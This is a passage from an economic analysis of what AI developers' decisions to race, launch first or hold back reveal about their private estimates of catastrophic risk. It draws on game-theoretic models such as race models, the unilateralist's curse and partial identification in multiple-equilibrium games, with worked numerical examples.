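When the shifters don't vary enough to give an exact answer, the analyst can often still find a bound. In the two-firm example, suppose B's distance cost is never more than 0.10 below A's. When A's signal is 0.40, the analyst can then trace A's cost only for signals of B up to 0.60. But when the firms are equally far from the site, A wins whenever B's signal is above 0.40, so the analyst also needs A's cost for signals of B above 0.60. If a higher signal for B never makes the job cheaper for A, that cost is at least 0.45. Its average is at most 0.65, because when B has its full advantage, A wins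 only if B's signal is above 0.60, and it then receives 0.65 on average. If the job cost more than that on average, A would have done better not to compete.

Combining these limits with the part the analyst can trace puts A's expected cost if it wins between about 0.44 and 0.58. The true figure is 0.475. Somaini derives similar bounds for any number of firms, also assuming that costs can't fall below a known level. The bounds still hold when B's distance varies too little to determine A's cost exactly, but they rely on the exclusion restriction. If B's distance also changed A's cost directly, the true figure could lie outside them.

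## How a race changes what a decision reveals

If a rival's AI system causes a catastrophe, a developer suffers along with everyone else, even if it stayed out of the race. It therefore has to compare the danger of its own system with the danger of the rival's. An outsider who sees the developer race learns something about that comparison, but may learn almost nothing about how dangerous the developer thinks either system is.

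### The cost of staying out

Suppose a developer has one rival, which will certainly build a powerful system unless the developer builds one first. Entering the race costs c and gives the developer a chance w of winning. The developer estimates the risk of catastrophe at rᵢ if its own system wins and at rⱼ if the rival's does. If it wins and there is no catastrophe, it gains a prize worth V. It loses L in a catastrophe, whichever system causes it.

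If the developer stays out, it expects to lose Lrⱼ. If it races, its expected payoff is

w[V(1 − rᵢ) − Lrᵢ] − (1 − w)Lrⱼ − c.

Racing is the better choice when this is at least −Lrⱼ, which simplifies to

w[V(1 − rᵢ) − L(rᵢ − rⱼ)] ≥ c.

In a race, the launch rule multiplies the loss only by the difference between the two risks, rather than by the whole risk as it did for a single developer.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000, and entry costs 10. (A loss this large assumes that the decision-makers care about more than their company's value.) With no rival and certain success, the developer builds only if the risk of catastrophe is below about 0.9%. If it instead has a 30% chance of winning against a rival whose system is equally risky, it races at any shared risk up to about 67%. The size of the catastrophic loss no longer affects the decision, because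 the developer faces the same risk whether or not it races. At a shared risk of 20%, for example, it races because it expects to lose 1,986 by racing and 2,000 by staying out.

If the two risks can differ, the highest risk at which the developer will race depends on what it thinks of its rival.

| Rival's risk, in the developer's view | Highest own risk at which it races |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
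| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 50.2% |

If a developer races, an outsider can conclude that the developer doesn't think its own system is much more dangerous than its rival's. But the developer could think that both systems are almost harmless or that each has an even chance of causing a catastrophe.

When the potential catastrophe is larger, the developer's choice reveals more precisely how it thinks its own risk compares with its rival's, but no more about how high it thinks either risk is. If the rival's risk is 20% and the loss is 1,000 instead of 10,000, the developer races as long as its own risk is below about 24%. If the loss is 100,000, the limit is 20.05%.

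To the extent that both developers share the same hazard, rᵢ and rⱼ rise and fall together, and the decision to race reveals little about them. The decision can reveal more about what makes one system safer than the other, such as better safeguards. Unfortunately, the shared hazard probably matters most to the public.

### A rival that deploys regardless

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses the same cancellation in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. Two players decide when to deploy. In the basic case, whoever deploys first takes the whole prize, and both players suffer equally if the system fails. This is the race condition with a winning chance of 1.

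With an entry cost of 10 and a shared risk of 20%, a player prefers deploying to being second if the prize is worth at least 12.5. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth at least about 2,500. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. If the loss from a catastrophe were ten times as large, the upper value would rise to about 25,000 and the lower one would stay at 12.5.

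The size of the catastrophe cancels out completely, but its probability still matters a little because a player can't enjoy the prize if the system fails. With a prize of 100, a player in this example deploys at any shared risk up to 90%, so deploying shows only that the player doesn't think disaster is nearly certain.

Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the players' payoffs. If he is right, outsiders should be careful interpreting a company's decision to carry on after an accident. The company may not have been worried by the accident, or it may now expect a catastrophe to be far worse and still see no advantage in letting its rival go first.

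Tan also considers a player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own risk at 20% and the rival's at 21%, deploying first lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 100 to it. It would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it increases with how much the player would lose in a catastrophe. A player that worries more about catastrophe can therefore be more eager to deploy, and an outsider would be wrong to take its haste as a sign of complacency. Tan finds this reasoning in public remarks by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, though a company that only wanted the prize could say the same.

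*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result using a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of doom. When the same resources are spread across more firms, the industry as a whole shifts towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for each firm, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

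The analysis of a single launch assumed that a company launches only if it expects to come out ahead. In this model, that holds only below the critical number of firms, so an analyst has to know whether the industry is above or below that number before inferring anything from the fact that firms are racing. Extra funding is just as hard to interpret, because more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk changes direction at the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms.

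### When holding back could prevent the harm

The race condition assumes that the rival will certainly build its system if the developer stays out. This assumption has an enormous effect on the result. Suppose instead that the rival would succeed with probability q, and that someone is still certain to succeed if both of them race. If the two systems are equally risky, the developer races when

wV(1 − r) − (1 − q)Lr ≥ c.

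The extra term is the harm the developer could expect to prevent by staying out. The table uses the same numbers as before, with w = 0.3.

| Chance that the rival builds it anyway | Highest shared risk at which the developer races |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 90% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 0% | 0.2% |

A 10% chance that the rival would fail or give up lowers the limit from 67% to 1.9%, because the developer then has a 10% chance of avoiding a loss a hundred times as large as the prize by staying out. If an outsider knew that the developer held this view of its rival, the decision to race would be strong evidence of a low risk estimate. But an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a company considered its rival's success 90% likely or 99.9% likely, and the limit is 1.9% in the first case and 50% in the second.

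Tan's model corresponds to the top row. He compares the leader's payoff with the follower's, assuming that the other player would deploy at the same moment with the same chance of success. Waiting therefore adds no time for safety research, although Tan assumes elsewhere that time makes AGI safer. If waiting delayed deployment even slightly, some of the expected loss would no longer cancel.

Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, in which two players each choose whether to race or hold back. According to Tan, mutual restraint becomes stable in that model once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. A player that races may therefore think the harm is smaller than the advantage of being first, but it may also race because it expects the other player to. Tan attributes the difference to timing,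 because his players are already racing when they choose.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge also advances, and disaster is possible only when the more capable firm's system is ahead of that knowledge. When the firms are level, they both pause if they are only slightly ahead of what is safe, but race if they are further ahead. A higher hazard or faster progress on safety makes pausing more likely in equilibrium.

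In this model, racing is a sign that the firms see relatively little danger, or that they are already too far past the safe level for a pause to be worthwhile. Most people would assume something close to the first explanation if they saw a company racing. In Tan's model, however, racing would be compatible with almost any level of danger.

### When developers choose the risk

So far, we have treated each system's risk as fixed, with the developer only estimating it. In an influential 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers choose the risk themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out the details.

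Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system will not cause a disaster. Safety slows the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. A firm gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if a rival does, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. The term e, called "enmity" in the model, measures how much the firm minds losing.

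When firms know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses as much safety as it can without tempting the second firm to overtake it. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second firm can win only by reducing its own to just under 0.2, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.2. If it loses, its payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

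The leader in this example accepts a 60% chance of disaster, and every firm knows it. An outsider who could see the leader's safety precautions and its lead could work out how much the firms mind losing. The outsider would have no hidden risk estimate to infer, because the model assumes that all the firms know exactly how safety precautions affect the risk. Anyone using the model to study private risk assessments would have to add them.

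Adding competitors raises the chance of disaster because it tends to shrink the gap between the leader and the next firm. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, that chance averages 83% with two firms and 92% with five.

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) let luck affect who wins. They call a race more decisive if a small lead gives a larger chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also compare races in which countries know each other's capabilities with races in which each knows only its own. Countries that discover a wide gap in capability compete less, while those that discover a narrow one cut safety drastically. On balance, sharing this information makes a race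 less risky unless the race is highly decisive.

News about a rival's capabilities can change how careful a developer is, so a company that shortens its safety tests after a rival's impressive launch may still consider its own system just as dangerous as it did the week before. The players in this model hide information about their own capabilities, rather than their assessments of the danger. A full model of AI developers would probably need both kinds of private information, and an analyst who saw only one decision would have trouble telling their effects apart.

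### One speed and several risk estimates

Even within a single model, the inferred risk can vary greatly with what the analyst assumes about competition. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safety a month of delay must bring before an AI company will accept the delay. In the model, three companies compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A year's lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, and a catastrophe caused by any of the companies leaves all three with nothing.

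Gan measures the danger by the cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the risk over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A company that arrives a month later loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It therefore accepts the extra month only if its own delay lowers H by at least 0.0275. But when one of the three companies slows down alone, H falls by only a third as much as if all three did. Each company therefore stops slowing down once a month's delay by the whole industry would lower H by less than about 0.083. If the probability of catastrophe is 75%, lowering H by 0.083 reduces that probability to about 73%.

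Gan uses these thresholds to compare policies, but an outsider could also use them to infer, from how fast the companies are moving, how much safety they think another month would bring. That inference depends on why the companies are moving at that speed.

| Assumption about the companies | Implied fall in H if all of them took another month |
|---|---|
| They set a common speed | 0.0025 |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.0075 |
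| They compete for the prize, but each weighs the danger as if the others would match its speed | 0.0275 |
| They race | 0.083 |

The last figure is 33 times the first. An analyst who believed the companies were coordinating would conclude that they saw almost no benefit in waiting longer, while one who believed they were racing would conclude that they saw a large benefit in waiting but that none would wait alone.

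The companies can also speed up or slow down without changing their beliefs about the danger. The next table shows how much of their computing power they use to make AI more capable, and how long they take to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Change to the race | Share spent on research | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 11% | 27.7 |
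| Three companies | 50% | 18 |
| Four or five companies | 95% | 14.6 |
| Three companies, a lead matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 |
| Three companies, a lead matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 |

These results assume that extra companies don't add to the total danger at a given speed. That is debatable, since each company builds another system that could fail. If each company does add its own danger, Gan finds that companies may slow down as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

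In Gan's model, a 25% rise in the productivity of safety research makes the three racing companies speed up, raising their research share from 50% to 61%. But a large enough fall in productivity also makes them speed up, to as much as the 95% maximum, because waiting then does less to reduce the danger. An outsider who saw the companies accelerate therefore couldn't tell whether they had gained or lost confidence in safety research.

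Gan's figures are illustrations rather than estimates. He takes the 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes the companies spend half their computing power on research, then adjusts the importance of a lead until three racing companies choose that share. Any probability of catastrophe from about 12% to at least 75% can produce the same speed if the analyst adjusts the importance of a lead to match.

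In the model, companies that see less than about a 12% risk of catastrophe would use more than half of their computing power for research even if a lead didn't matter. This would let an outsider infer that a company using half or less sees a risk of at least about 12%. But the model's companies earn nothing from customers during the race, so fear of catastrophe is their only reason to hold computing power back from research. A real company might use half of its computing power to serve paying customers and see no danger.

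### Harms that fall on one developer

Developers' decisions are better evidence of how they assess a risk when the harm wouldn't also affect their rivals. If thieves steal a company's customer data, that company faces the lawsuits. It may also lose customers to a rival and so fall behind in the race. It could have avoided these losses by not releasing the product, so they don't cancel out when it compares releasing with not releasing.

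Let K be the cost of such a failure to the developer and f its probability if the developer wins. If the two systems carry the same risk of catastrophe, r, the developer races when

w[V(1 − r) − Kf] ≥ c.

Suppose K is 1,000, a tenth of the cost of the catastrophe, and the other numbers are as in the first example. If the developer races, it must put f at no more than 6.7%, however small it thinks r is. If it thinks r is 20%, it must put f at no more than 4.7%. The same decision is compatible with a catastrophe risk of up to 67%, so it reveals much more about the smaller harm than about the larger one.

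Liability could make a catastrophe count in the same way, provided that people survived to enforce it. *The Suicide Region* (2025), an earlier version of Tan's paper, adds a loss that only the player who deploys bears. With a 20% risk and a private loss of 1,000, the minimum prize needed to tempt a player into deploying first rises from 12.5 to 262.5. If a company expected to pay such damages, its decision to launch would be better evidence that it considered the risk low.

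Decisions about lesser harms could also reveal how a developer views catastrophic risk if both kinds of harm had the same causes. Tan, arguing for liability, reasons that limited and existential disasters both result from a failure to make AI do what its developers intend, and that a developer can't reliably tell beforehand which kind it is risking. If so, a company that holds back a system for fear of lawsuits may also be worried about something much worse. But this link is an assumption. A company can know a lot about how often its system leaks data and very little about whether people could lose control of it. Some precautions, such as limits on dangerous requests, may be aimed at misuse rather than the system's own behaviour.

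Whether a harm is shared can also depend on how people react to it. Bova and colleagues give the example of a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology, which would hurt all the firms equally. If the government closed only the company responsible, its rivals might benefit. To interpret that company's caution, an analyst would need to know which reaction the company expected.

Many harms fall on neither the developer nor its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. It mentions AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which harm victims psychologically and socially. If a developer expects a harm to have no consequences for itself and doesn't care about the victims, it makes the same choice whether it thinks the harm is rare or common.

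## What it means to launch first or hold back

When several developers could release similar systems, the one that launches first is probably among the least worried. Suppose five developers have each finished a system with the same 10% hazard. Each developer's estimate of that hazard has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between 6% and 14%. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the five averages about 5.3%. If the developer with the lowest estimate launches first, an outsider who inferred that estimate perfectly and took it as the best guide to the danger would underestimate the hazard by about half.

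This is the winner's curse again, applied to the timing of a launch instead of the price of a job. The outsider can correct for it because the four developers that held back also revealed something about their private risk assessments.

### Counting the developers that held back

Suppose the outsider had no prior opinion about the hazard and infers that the first developer to launch estimated it at 5.3%. If nobody else could have launched, the best guess for the hazard is 5.3%. If one other developer could have launched but had a higher estimate, the best guess rises to 7.6%. With two such developers it is 8.7%, and with four it is 10%. The amount added is the average gap between the hazard and the lowest estimate, which is 0.56 standard deviations with two developers in total, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five. With five developers, the outsider's guess has a standard deviation of 2.7 points,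 which makes it more precise than a single developer's estimate (4 points) but less precise than the average of all five estimates (1.8 points).

Outsiders will rarely know a developer's exact risk estimate, but they may be able to work out the highest risk at which it would launch. Suppose this limit is 6% for all five developers, and each considers only its own estimate.

| True hazard | Chance that at least one launches | Chance that exactly one launches |
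|---|---|---|
| 4% | 99.7% | 3% |
| 6% | 97% | 16% |
| 10% | 58% | 40% |
| 14% | 11% | 10% |

One launch and four refusals are most likely when the hazard is about 9.4%, because each of the five developers then has a one-in-five chance of an estimate below 6%. If the hazard were 4%, most of them would probably have launched. An outsider who noted only that somebody had launched, and ignored the refusals, would favour the low hazards, because they make at least one launch almost certain. If nobody had launched, the outsider could practically rule out a hazard of 4%.

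A developer's inaction suggests that it estimated a higher risk than the developer that launched only if it had a system ready and would have launched it with the same estimate. If two of the four weren't ready, the best guess in the first example is 8.7% instead of 10%. A developer that held back because it feared larger lawsuits may have had the same estimate as the one that launched. The order of launches may also depend mostly on who finishes first. In that case, the first developer to launch isn't especially optimistic, and the full correction overstates the hazard. Inaction after the first launch is even harder to interpret, because the others may think they have missed their chance.

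### One launch is enough

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg study a group of people who can each take an action that would affect everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each person wants what is best for everyone and acts if, by their own estimate, the action would do more good than harm. The action then happens too often, because only one person has to overestimate its value. If its net harm equals one standard deviation of their errors, one person deciding alone has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With five people, the chance that at least one does so is 58%. That matches the third row of the table, where the hazard is one standard deviation above the developers' limit.

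The winner of an auction pays for the item and bears the loss if it was too optimistic, so bidders can protect themselves by offering less. In the unilateralist's case, nobody pays to act, so a cautious person can only require a more favorable estimate before acting. Everyone bears the result, including those who refused to act. Bostrom and his co-authors also stress that bidders want a good deal for themselves, while the people in their model want to help everyone. A dangerous launch could therefore come from a developer that cares a great deal about the public but has underestimated the hazard. Real developers also want to beat their rivals, which the model leaves out.

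An outsider could easily misread inaction, as one of the paper's historical examples shows. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two in 1859, and the rabbits multiplied into the country's most hated pest. Most of the others had probably never considered the idea, so we can't conclude from their inaction that they had judged it unwise.

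The curse reverses when any member of the group can block an action. If all five developers had to approve a launch, the most worried one would decide, and its estimate would average about 14.7%. An outsider who inferred that estimate from a veto should adjust it downwards.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often limit the damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing are meant to catch such problems. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives a system to outside testers may be relying on them to find any danger, so one can infer little from this step about the developer's own risk estimate. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he considered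 future AI an example of all three.

### Correcting twice

Developers can allow for the curse themselves, as rational bidders do, by asking what a launch is worth if everyone else has decided against it. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, an action's true value and the errors in estimating it both follow bell curves with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each person in a group of two, and to 1 in a group of four.

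Suppose each of our five developers is willing to accept a hazard of up to 6%. The developer with the lowest estimate should expect the hazard to be about 4.7 percentage points higher than its estimate, so it should launch only if that estimate is about 1.3% or less. If the true hazard is 10%, this rule lowers the chance that anyone launches from 58% to 7%. If the true hazard is 3%, someone still launches 87% of the time.

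Suppose an outsider knows about the 6% limit and sees one developer launch, and that developer was only just willing to. The outsider's conclusion should depend on whether the developers allowed for the curse.

| | Developer's own estimate | Best guess of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Developers ignore the curse | 6% | 10.7% |
| Developers allow for it | 1.3% | 6% |

The 6% in the second row already accounts for the bad news that the other four held back. An outsider who added another 4.7 points would correct for it twice.

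It is hard to know which row applies. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can usually do the calculation, which requires an estimate of how many others could act. The auction experiments suggest that people make part of the correction. An outsider who can't tell how much the developers corrected should probably treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

### When one exit triggers another

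Developers can also learn from one another during a race. In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) model two firms that pay to keep working on the same invention. The first to succeed takes the whole prize, and a firm that quits can't return. Each firm starts with a private signal about whether the invention is feasible. After that, it sees only whether anyone has succeeded and whether its rival has quit.

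Suppose every signal between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a higher signal means the invention looks less feasible. Continuing is worthwhile while the average of the two signals is below some limit, which falls as time passes without a success. Take a firm with a signal of 0.60:

- If its rival is still working when the firm is about to quit, the rival's signal must be below 0.60, since a rival with a higher signal would already have left. Such signals average 0.30, so the firm expects the two signals to average 0.45. It therefore plans to stay until the limit falls to 0.45.
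- A rival with a signal of 0.62 plans to leave slightly earlier, when the limit is 0.465. Its exit reveals its signal, and the firm learns that the true average is 0.61. It quits immediately and wishes it had left long before.

Moscarini and Squintani call this the *survivor's curse*. Each firm stays partly because the other does, and each overestimates how promising the invention looks to its rival. In the example, the remaining firm carries on only if its signal is less than half the quitter's, so half the time the first exit triggers the second. A firm can also regret quitting when it then sees its better-informed rival carry on.

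The paper suggests a test for private information. Firms with different costs would normally quit at different times if they had the same information, so if they quit almost together, each probably knew something that mattered to the other. Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth generation" computer projects that Japan, the United States, Britain and a European programme began in the 1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s.

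The signals in this model concern whether the invention will work, not whether it is dangerous, but part of the reasoning also applies to AI risk. If one AI developer shelves a system and a second soon does the same, an outsider shouldn't count the two decisions as independent warnings. In the example, the second exit shows only that the second firm's signal was between 0.31 and 0.62. Likewise, the second developer's own tests may have been fairly reassuring.

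The test for private information applies less well to AI developers. A second developer could stop without learning anything about the danger, because its rival's exit makes holding back more likely to prevent a catastrophe. A developer should also become more confident in a system after months of testing without finding a problem, whereas firms trying to invent something lose confidence as months pass without success.

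### Bad news that nobody shares

The model in *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) is closer to the case of danger. Several firms are considering the same project, and only the first to invest can profit. If a firm privately discovers while waiting that the project is bound to fail, it drops out.

Suppose there are two firms and an even chance that the project is sound. If it is flawed, each firm has an even chance of finding out by the date on which both plan to invest. A firm that has found nothing puts the chance that the project is sound at 67%. If it then gets to invest first, with a coin toss deciding ties, it lowers its estimate to 57%, because it is more likely to be first when its rival has found a flaw and stayed away. If firms always published their bad news, a firm that had found no flaw and seen none reported by its rival would put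 the chance at 80%, and it would learn nothing more from investing first.

Whether an AI developer's inaction is reassuring or worrying therefore depends on its habits of disclosure. If it reliably reports serious problems and has reported none, that is a reason to think the danger is lower. If it keeps its results secret and doesn't launch when it otherwise would have, it may have found a serious problem.

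Bobtcheff and colleagues cite evidence from the drug industry that companies learn from their rivals' exits. Joshua Krieger found in 2021 that a company is more likely to drop a project after a rival drops one that uses similar technology, even though the rival's exit makes the company less likely to be beaten to the market.

### Fear of coming second

A developer may also lower its standards over time without becoming less worried. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) consider two firms that secretly improve their inventions until one ends the race by patenting. Early on, neither has made much progress, so each can wait for a valuable invention without much fear of coming second. Later, each suspects that its rival is only one improvement away from filing, and becomes willing to patent something less valuable.

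If a similar fear affects AI developers, an outsider should compare releases made at the same stage of a race. A developer that insists on a year of safety work early in the race might later settle for six months, even if its opinion of the danger hasn't changed.

Secrecy slows this race down. If the firms could see each other's progress, each would rush to patent first, accepting low-value inventions from the start. A larger prize wouldn't necessarily make them hurry. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that stronger patent rights can delay patenting when research is expensive compared with developing the invention, because stronger rights also make further improvements more valuable.

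### When the winner knows less

The developer that launches first may also have worse information than its rivals, partly because an estimate with larger random errors is more likely to be the lowest of several. If one of the five developers in the first example had errors with a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 4, it would have the lowest estimate 31% of the time, compared with about 17% for each of the others.

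Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, found another reason. They model a race between an established firm and a startup that differ only in that the established firm has better information about whether an invention is feasible. Suppose the invention has a 50% chance of being feasible before either firm receives its signal, and the established firm's signal is right 80% of the time and the startup's 70%. The work is worth doing if the chance of feasibility is above 30%.

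If the established firm gets bad news, it puts the chance at 20% and stays out. It could wait to see what the startup does, but the startup's information isn't good enough to justify the expense of waiting. A startup with good news sees the established firm stay out and lowers its estimate from 70% to 37%, which is still high enough to continue. With any other combination of signals, the firms have equal chances of winning, so the startup wins more often. This is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one when the startup's information is much worse.

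The result disappears if the firms can't observe each other's exits, because the startup can no longer learn from its rival. Awaya and Krishna also note that the startup could look overconfident even when it is behaving rationally. A small AI developer that carries on after a better-informed one has stopped may have taken the warning into account and still found the risk acceptable, so an outsider can't conclude that it ignored the warning.

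### When developers rely on the same tests

All these corrections are weaker if the developers make the same mistakes. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the 2016 paper, that real decision-makers are likely to have overlapping information and that a model allowing for this would be far more complex.

AI developers may use the same published tests or hire the same outside evaluators, so their estimates may share some error. The next table uses the same five developers and 10% hazard as before. Each estimate still has a standard deviation of 4 points, but part of the error is now common to all five. The last column shows how uncertain the outsider remains after making the right correction.

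| Share of the error variance that is common | Average lowest estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 2.7 points |
| Half | 6.7% | 3.4 points |
| Nine-tenths | 8.5% | 3.9 points |
| All | 10% | 4 points |

The first developer to launch is less unusual when the developers' errors overlap, so the outsider should make a smaller correction. If half the variance is common, the correction is to add 3.3 points to the lowest estimate, and adding 4.7 would overstate the hazard on average. But the corrected estimate is also less reliable, because the developers that held back provide little independent evidence.

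Shared errors matter most when the developers agree. Suppose again that each of the five developers will launch if its own estimate is 6% or less. If the true hazard is 10% and their errors are independent, all five will launch only about once in 10,000 cases. If they all depend on the same test, all five will launch 16% of the time. An outsider who wrongly thought the tests were independent would take five launches as almost conclusive evidence against a 10% hazard, even though a single test could have misled all five.

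## When developers misjudge their rivals

The same estimates of danger can lead developers either to race or to hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Suppose two developers face the same choice, and each receives one of these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 60 | 10 |
| Developer races | 50 | 40 |

Both developers holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. If both hold back, switching to racing would lower a developer's payoff from 60 to 50. If both race, switching to holding back would lower it from 40 to 10. The developers would be better off if they both held back, but each does better by racing if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other will race.

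In auctions, an analyst can often ignore this problem, because the firms' past bids show how rivals behave as long as the firms keep to one equilibrium. AI developers haven't made enough comparable decisions for an analyst to learn this from their past choices.

### Bounds that hold in any equilibrium

Suppose that without danger, racing would be worth 70 against a rival that holds back and 60 against one that races. The payoffs in the table then imply that each developer expects to lose 20 from harm its own system might cause. This expected loss is pL in the launch rule.

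Holding back together is an equilibrium when each developer expects to lose at least 10, and racing together is an equilibrium when each expects to lose at most 50. If both expected losses are between 10 and 50, either can happen. An outsider who sees both developers race can therefore conclude only that neither expects to lose more than 50. An outsider who assumed that developers always hold back together when they can would conclude that at least one of them expects to lose less than 10.

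The economist Elie Tamer showed in 2003 how to analyse such games without assuming which equilibrium the players choose. In 2009, Federico Ciliberto and Tamer used this approach to study which routes airlines decide to serve. The analyst considers many possible distributions of the hidden costs and makes two calculations for each:

1. How often would an outcome be the only equilibrium? It must happen at least that often.
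2. How often would it be an equilibrium at all? It can't happen more often than that.

The analyst rejects any distribution for which the observed frequency falls outside these limits. Whatever remains is the bound.

For example, suppose each developer's expected loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some unknown maximum, and the developers know each other's losses. If the maximum is 100, racing together is an equilibrium in 25% of cases. In 16% of cases, holding back together is also an equilibrium, so racing together is the only equilibrium in 9%. Both developers will therefore race in 9% to 25% of cases.

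Suppose an analyst's records show that both developers race 16% of the time. The maximum could then be anything from 75 to 125. The analyst would get 75 by assuming that developers hold back together whenever that is an equilibrium, and 125 by assuming that they race together whenever they can. The analyst could not tell which assumption was right from more records of the same kind.

Other data could narrow the range. If one developer expects to lose less than 10 and the other more than 50, the only equilibrium is for the first to race and the second to hold back, so the frequency of such cases is informative. Exclusion restrictions also help, and *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) credits Tamer among others with first showing this for games with a few distinct choices. But all these calculations need many comparable cases. With a single pair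 of developers, the analyst has only the limits of 10 and 50.

The bounds also depend on what the analyst assumes the players know. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) compares such assumptions in a simulated game between two firms and finds that they are crucial to how wide the bounds are. Our example relied on the strong assumption that each developer knows the other's expected loss, which is hard to believe if outsiders can't verify it. Secrecy wouldn't remove the multiple equilibria either. If everyone knew only that both losses were between 20 and 40, there would still be one equilibrium in which both developers race and another in which both hold back.

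### When expectations are wrong

A developer may be out of equilibrium because it is wrong about its rival. Even if the payoffs stay the same, the highest expected loss at which it races depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race.

| Chance that the rival races, in the developer's view | Highest expected loss at which the developer races |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 50% | 30 |
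| 75% | 40 |
| 100% | 50 |

Suppose a developer expects to lose 30, and its rival actually races 25% of the time. The developer would hold back if it knew this, but it races if it puts the chance at 75%. An outsider who assumes that the developer has judged its rival correctly will conclude that it expects to lose no more than 20. A developer that overestimates the chance that its rival will race therefore looks like one that sees little danger. If it underestimates that chance and holds back, it looks more worried than it is.

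Firms do misjudge their rivals. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of how economists study competition over time, says such mistakes are more likely in new markets and after changes in regulation. It cites evidence from American telecommunications and British electricity after deregulation, and from the early years of fast food in Britain. Advanced AI is also a new market, so its developers may be more likely to make these mistakes.

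Economists sometimes replace equilibrium with a theory of how people form their expectations. In *level-k* models, a level-1 developer has some simple belief about its rivals, a level-2 developer thinks all its rivals are level 1, and so on. Suppose both developers expect to lose 20, and the level-1 developer thinks its rival will toss a coin to decide whether to race or hold back. It will race, and so will developers at every higher level. If the level-1 developer instead thinks its rival will hold back, developers at every level hold back. The theory gives a single answer, but the answer depends on the starting belief the analyst chooses.

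Another approach, which the survey attributes to Fershtman and Pakes, requires firms' expectations to match only what they have experienced in recurring situations. This assumption is more modest, but it gives little information about an AI developer facing a decision for the first time.

### Recovering expectations from choices

Factors that shift a rival's costs can also help an analyst find out whether a firm misjudges that rival. If the firm responds to such a factor, it must be because it expects the rival to behave differently. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2020) gives the rival's input prices, productivity and capital stock as possible examples.

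In our example, one of the rival's costs can be high, medium or low, and the analyst has worked out how willing the developer is to race in each case.

| Rival's cost | How often the rival races | Highest expected loss at which the developer races |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 18 |
| Medium | 40% | 26 |
| Low | 60% | 28 |

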